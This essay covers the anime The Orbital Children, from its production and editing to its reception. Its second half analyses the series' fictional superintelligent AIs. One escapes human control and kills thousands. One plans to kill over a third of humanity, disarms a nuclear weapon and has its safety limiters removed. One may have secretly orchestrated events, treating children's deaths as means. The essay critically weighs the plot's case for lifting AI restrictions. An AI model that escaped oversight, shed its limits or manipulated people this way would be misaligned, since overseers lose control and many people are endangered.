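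Iso controlled the animation itself much less than his full limited method might suggest. Yoshida, who worked for both Miyazaki and Iso, says that Miyazaki corrects the drawings himself, while Iso leaves them largely to the animators and concentrates on controlling what comes afterwards. Yoshida sometimes felt bad about this, because he thought some things would have looked better if Iso had drawn them. Iso could be relaxed partly because of the people he had hired. The main animator was Toshiyuki Inoue, whom Iso regards as his teacher in movement and who works so fast that Yoshida compared standing next to him to being a foot soldier facing a tank.

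Yoshida's designs also stayed close to Iso's sketches. Yoshida says there is nothing of his own style in Tōya, whose eyes are Iso's trademark, though he took more liberties with the other characters. The characters are simple to draw, which left the animators more time for movement. They needed that time because the usual ways of drawing weight don't apply in low gravity.

Iso's main technical experiment was with Blender, a free 3D graphics program. He had told CollectionDX that pen and paper was already so complete that nobody could reform it much, and that he was looking for a breakthrough in digital drawing or some hybrid of 2D and 3D. On *The Orbital Children*, a 3D artist built the station and its elevator in Blender, but the program mainly supported hand drawing. An animator can use a model like this to see how a curved corridor looks from any angle, then draw the characters to match.

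Iso urged Yoshida to try Blender, but Yoshida never found the time once production had started, and he did nearly all his animation and corrections on paper. Around the third episode, he started using an iPad to redraw the characters in the storyboards before giving them to the key animators. Until then he had handed the storyboards over without redrawing them and spent too long correcting the key drawings, which now needed only small adjustments.

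At the end, Iso composited all this material in After Effects. He could add effects and still adjust the key animation at this stage, so he had final control over every shot without having to draw it.

### Six hours into three

Iso had enough material for about six hours. He tried to cut it to the two hours of an ordinary film but ended up with three. He says he left out what happens before the accident in the first episode and much of daily life in space. He says he also cut a number of scenes, especially towards the end, that were important to both the plot and the theme. He would like to release a director's cut.

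Honda disputes that the series was shortened. The client had ordered six 20-minute episodes, but each grew to about 30 minutes because Iso's scenario was too interesting to fit. He reckons this made the series as long as nine television episodes, so it was "more like a short one that got lengthened". The two accounts are compatible, since the order came to exactly the two hours Iso was aiming for, and Honda was comparing the finished series with that order while Iso was comparing it with his longer script. Honda also admits dropping scenes Iso had already storyboarded, for lack of time and money, and says he would love to make a complete version if he had the funds.

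The loss is easiest to notice in the last episode. In half an hour, Tōya has to save Konoha, the crew has to deal with the comet and get off the station, and an epilogue set six months later has to explain how the world has changed. The missing scenes of ordinary life might have helped as well. *Dennō Coil* had 26 episodes, enough to make viewers feel at home in Daikoku before the children were in real danger, whereas Anshin starts to break up in the first episode.

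### Release and reviews

Netflix released all six episodes on 28 January 2022, the day the first half opened in Japanese cinemas. (Some sources wrongly give 20 January for the Netflix release.) The second half opened in cinemas on 11 February, and each half ran for two weeks. Honda was glad of the screenings because he could see how people reacted. He said that when a work is only on Netflix, its makers don't know who is watching or how many.

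Critics liked *The Orbital Children*. Toussaint Egan of Polygon called it "a triumph of imagination and craft" and an accomplished successor to *Dennō Coil*. Caitlin Moore of Anime News Network recommended it to almost everyone and called it a must for *Dennō Coil* fans. She also judged it one of the best anime series of the year so far, though she was writing in April and gave it a B+, which is a good grade but slightly lower than her praise suggests. These comparisons with *Dennō Coil* don't show how well the series works for the newcomers Iwase had in mind, and without viewing figures it is hard to say how many of them watched it.

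Iso has resisted the science fiction label for the series, although the interviewers at Full Frontal told Yoshida that it looked to them like very well-made hard science fiction. Yoshida defended Iso's position, arguing that if adults assign the story to a genre, children will see it only in that way. He would rather children took it as a world of its own.

### Since 2022

Gaku Tanigaki drew a manga version of *The Orbital Children*, which the publisher Shueisha serialised on its *Tonari no Young Jump* website from 12 May 2023 to 2 February 2024. Iso published a volume of production notes on the series in August 2022. Production +h, which was founded to make the series, went on to adapt Inio Asano's manga *Dead Dead Demon's Dededede Destruction*.

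Iso's filmography lists no later work as director. The database FlickList gives him an animation credit on *HYPERSONIC Music Club* (2023). If this is correct, it would be a small exception to his retirement. In 2023, Full Frontal asked Yoshida whether he would join Iso's next project. Yoshida said he didn't yet know what it was, but would want to take part if the timing worked out. He expected Iso to change the drawing style again, in which case Yoshida might work as a key animator instead of the designer.

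## Superintelligent AI in The Orbital Children and Iso's stated views

The AI story in *The Orbital Children* begins about a decade before the children meet on the space hotel. By 2034, an AI called Seven had become more intelligent than any earlier machine. Its early inventions were useful, but its later ones killed thousands of people, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Orbital Children, The*. Humans lost control of Seven, and it was destroyed. The United Nations, relaunched for the age of AI, then required every AI to have intelligence limiters, 26 restrictions on how intelligent it can become. Removing a limiter without authorisation is a crime.

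### Seven's poem and the comet

Before its end, Seven produced a mass of cryptic data that people call the Seven Poem, though it is not verse. Most people in 2045 think it is occult nonsense. A hacker group called John Doe treats it as prophecy and has spent years decoding it. One deciphered line reads "36.79% of all human beings must be eliminated immediately". John Doe takes this to mean that overpopulation will wreck the environment and kill everyone unless that share of humanity dies first. (Lost in Anime's *Chikyuugai Shounen Shoujo 06 End and Series Review* (2022) gives the figure as 36.9 per cent. But 36.79 is 100 divided by *e*, the base of natural logarithms, so it is probably the number Iso meant.)

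In 2045, companies steer comets close to Earth to mine them for water and carbon. Drones spray a comet with microscopic machines, which spread over its surface as a thin film of computers and engines. John Doe hijacks one of these comets and loads it with a backup copy of Seven. The comet becomes Second Seven, a quantum computer that can choose its own course. John Doe intends it to hit the Earth.

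Tōya and Konoha, the two Moon-born children, also have brain implants designed by Seven. Fifteen children were born on the Moon, and ten died before the age of three because of the low gravity. The implants kept the other five alive by regulating their hormones. They should have dissolved before puberty but did so only partly, and three of the five died. Nobody else understands Seven's technology well enough to repair it. Tōya has therefore been removing the limiters from his drone, Dakky, hoping it will become intelligent enough to save Konoha and himself. He also talks of turning it on the people of Earth, whom he blames for abandoning the two of them. Taiyō, the junior UN official, has come to the station to stop him.

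### How the limits come off

The fragments that strike the station carry the comet's machines, which spread through it in a glowing pattern and infect Twelve, the station's AI. Taiyō combines the AI of his drone, Bright, with Dakky's to fight the infection. A UN ship the crew expected to rescue them turns out to be a warship. It fires a nuclear weapon at the comet, which Second Seven hacks and disarms. Nasa, the nurse, then reveals that she belongs to John Doe. She destroys the antenna the children need to talk to the comet and, once trapped, opens an airlock and is lost in space. Taiyō, who came to enforce the limits, authorises the combined drone to remove its last limit.

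The drone reaches Second Seven through Konoha's implant, which turns out to be capable of quantum communication. An AI prefaces its explanation of how this works with "I don't quite understand it, but". Konoha senses that Second Seven is like a child. *The Deep Themes of Orbital Children* (Dupree and Thomas, 2022) explains that John Doe built it from carefully selected information and gave it no way to distinguish individual humans from humanity as a whole. It may therefore see killing a third of the population to save the rest as much like pruning a tree.

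The children and the crew argue over whether to connect Second Seven to the internet, where it will also see the worst of people. SlashFilm's *The Orbital Children Is A Complex, Thrilling Sci-Fi Adventure About Technology* quotes the case for connecting it, which compares the AI to a child: would a child who saw only what adults had edited to fit their biases grow up good, and would one who saw everything grow up bad? They connect Second Seven, which also removes the last limits on its intelligence, and it agrees to turn away from the collision.

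Konoha's heart then stops. Tōya links his implant to hers and enters the AI's mind, where he meets countless versions of himself from parallel timelines. Dupree and Jing (2022), in *The Orbital Children Ending Explained*, attribute Seven's original superintelligence to this contact between timelines. Twelve, which has merged with Second Seven, helps Tōya look for a way to save Konoha while the crew try to revive her with a defibrillator, and she survives. The comet and the abandoned station break up in the atmosphere, and the Earth cools by about one degree.

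### Does knowing people make an AI spare them?

The plot can be read as an argument for lifting restrictions on AI. An AI that knows too little will misjudge humanity. If it learns more, it will see people as individuals and therefore not destroy them, so lifting its restrictions is safer than keeping them.

The series makes a good case that an AI with too little knowledge will misjudge humanity, but Second Seven is ignorant because John Doe, an illegal group, filtered its information, not because of the legal limiters, which cap intelligence. The AIs under the legal limits behave rather well. When the infection traps Mina behind a bulkhead, Twelve opens it before shutting down. Seven had no limiters, and its inventions killed thousands. The plot is therefore a stronger argument against indoctrinating an AI than against capping its intelligence. The internet connection gives Second Seven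 more information and removes its last limits at the same time, so the viewer can't tell which one changed its mind.

It is less clear that more knowledge would lead an AI to see people as individuals. The internet holds an enormous number of people's accounts of their own lives, which Second Seven lacks, but Dupree and Thomas point out that it overrepresents people who spend their lives online. They suspect that a real AI would become "incredibly racist", like Microsoft's chatbot, presumably Tay, which was posting racist messages within a day of its launch in 2016. Current language models learn from a large part of the web, and their developers still have to train them further to behave well.

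The comparison with a child has the same weakness. A child who sees an unfiltered world usually has years to take it in and adults to ask about it, and is born ready to become attached to people, whereas Second Seven gets everything at once. Dupree and Thomas accept the lesson for children, but in their version adults also give children the tools to judge what they see.

The weakest step is from seeing people as individuals to sparing them, since a good con artist understands the victim very well and still does harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, published in 2012, makes the more general claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. If that is right, an AI could read everything people have written about their hopes and still have no reason to care what happens to them.

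A scene in the last episode supports this objection. By then Second Seven has read the internet and agreed to change course. Tōya begs it for the key to saving Konoha, and it answers that this is "not important". Lost in Anime calls this the finale's critical moment and describes the AI as having learned the difference between humans and humanity while still finding the idea alien. So Second Seven has spared billions of people but doesn't yet care whether Konoha lives. Dupree and Jing, however, credit the two children with teaching it empathy. If they are right, reading the internet was not enough, and Second Seven learned empathy from Tōya's refusal to give Konoha up.

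A different reply to Bostrom fits the series better. His thesis allows an AI to know a lot without having good goals, but doesn't say that this always happens. John Doe built Second Seven to save humanity, so it is not indifferent to begin with. An AI with a roughly good goal but a crude understanding of it may well improve as it learns more, as a well-meaning doctor does. Tōya changes in a similar way. At first he values Konoha and dismisses everyone on Earth, but he changes his mind after a few hours with three people from there. However, on this reading the happy ending depends on the AI's original goal, which the children can't inspect and didn't help choose.

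### A decision that nobody can take back

The children may have judged Second Seven correctly, but if they had been wrong, they couldn't have corrected the mistake. By the end it is ten times more intelligent than Seven was, and it had disarmed a nuclear weapon before it even went online, so nobody could put limits back on it. The children had no time to loosen its restrictions in small steps, as engineers might, and stop at the first bad sign.

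Their defence is that the alternative was near-certain disaster. The comet was on its way, the UN had already tried force, and Second Seven was out of human control with or without the internet. This is a strong reply, but it depends on how likely the gamble was to go wrong. Suppose leaving the AI alone means 36.79 per cent of humanity dies, and connecting it either saves everyone or kills everyone. Counting only people now alive, connecting it is the better choice if the chance of killing everyone is below 36.79 per cent. But survivors of the comet could have descendants, and extinction would prevent that. Anyone who values those future people will want the risk to be far lower, and nobody on the station can estimate it.

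The emergency also excuses removing limits only when an unrestricted AI is already about to kill billions. It is no reason to abolish limiters in ordinary times, though the ending may seem to suggest otherwise. If anything, John Doe's ability to put a copy of Seven on a comet suggests that the law was too weak. Tōya's drone is a harder case for defenders of the law. He started hacking it before anyone knew about the comet, understandably, because he and Konoha were dying. Without that illegal work, the children would have had a weaker machine when they needed it. A law with a quick, supervised way to grant exceptions might have served everybody better, and Taiyō more or less improvises such a process when he gives his permission.

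### Whose plan was it?

Six months later, the children begin to suspect that Seven planned all of it. Mina livestreamed much of the disaster and became very famous. The story has inspired people, mostly young, to move into space, and forecasters expect 36.79 per cent of humanity to emigrate over the next 50 years. On this reading, the Seven Poem meant that those people had to leave the Earth, and John Doe mistook a forecast of emigration for an order to kill. Dupree and Jing call the twist "ludicrous, almost comical" but think it ties the plot together, because the threat of mass death becomes a bluff to hold the world's attention.

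It also explains some odd behaviour by Nasa. Her gun turns out to be fake, she kills only herself, and she uses her last moments to urge Konoha not to accept death. She may have understood more of the poem than she let on, or she may just have had second thoughts.

The prophecy fits the outcome only loosely. In the poem, the elimination was to happen "immediately", but the emigration is a 50-year projection that has barely begun. Believers often reinterpret a prophecy once its old meaning has failed, and the children, who have no confirmation from Seven, could be doing the same.

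If they are right, the plan undercuts the argument for openness. The AI was playing its part in a scheme older than itself, so the children didn't talk an ignorant AI out of a massacre. Konoha's escape from what she calls the cradle of fate was also part of the plan. Seven had to leave the implants undissolved on purpose so that its successor could reach her and Tōya through them, and three children died of those implants. Seven thus worked for humanity while treating individual people as material, which is the fault the internet was meant to cure in Second Seven. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction reads the series as a firm "No" to the question of whether the greater good can justify terrible deeds, but that answer is hard to reconcile with a happy ending that depends on such deeds.

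Reviewers disagree about whether Second Seven survives. Lost in Anime writes that it "effectively committed suicide in the service of humanity", while The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes it as surviving. The epilogue suggests that it survives, since the children receive a message from Second Seven calling them into deep space. The scene is cheerful, but the AI's intentions for the children are unknown, and they could not stop it if those intentions were bad.

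### What Iso has said

Critics have tended to treat the series as a statement about AI. Cormack's survey of AI in anime, *Not Every Artificial Intelligence is Out To Kill You* (2023), contrasts the upbeat tone of many Japanese works with the murderous machines of *2001*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. Cormack calls the second half of *The Orbital Children* a "thought-provoking treatise" on a godlike AI and how it might view humanity, and compares it to Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End* and Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep*. The contrast with Hollywood is loose, since the survey also includes an AI that goes berserk in a skyscraper in *Cyber City Oedo 808* and the insane virtual singer of *Macross Plus*.

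Iso's remarks are more modest. In the Netflix interview that We Got This Covered reported, he mentioned AI as one of many new things that will emerge, and said, "I bet children will use those products in unexpected ways." This fits Tōya and his drone, as well as the children of *Dennō Coil*, who turn software errors into pocket money. He wasn't commenting on whether AI will be safe. In the same interview, he said that science fiction is basically about predicting the future, but that a story that aims only for reality becomes "a bit boring".

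In February 2022, Iso explained to the news site GIGAZINE his preference for a bright future over another dystopia. This is a writer's view of which stories are worth writing, and someone could hold it while expecting real AI to turn out badly. That month the site Gadget Tsushin also published an interview with Iso, with a headline that included the question of whether AI revolt is Hollywood's wish. The rest of the headline is about a version of space that even Japan's supposedly unambitious younger generation would want to visit. It reads like an editor's list of talking points, and is weak evidence that Iso has a theory about American films.

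Lost in Anime reports that Iso, partly crediting the novelist Haruki Murakami, called fiction a "cradle" that protected him from his own negativity about the world. Even where reality offers no solution, he said, "I think we can do something in the world of fiction." The series uses the same image, drawing on the rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's remark that the Earth is humanity's cradle but nobody can live in a cradle forever. Tōya has to leave his cradle, which is space, while Taiyō decides to stay on Earth and look after the cradle for others. Lost in Anime concludes that Iso is offering viewers a few hours of hope, without believing that anyone will follow the path he shows. That seems a better guide to his intentions than reading the plot as advice on how to handle a superintelligence.

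Iso does not appear to have taken a public position on AI regulation, on whether real AI systems should have limits like those in the series, or on generative AI in animation. He may have discussed these subjects in Japanese interviews little noticed abroad. He expressed his hope for a breakthrough in digital drawing in 2018 or earlier, before image generators came into wide use, so it does not indicate what he thinks of them.
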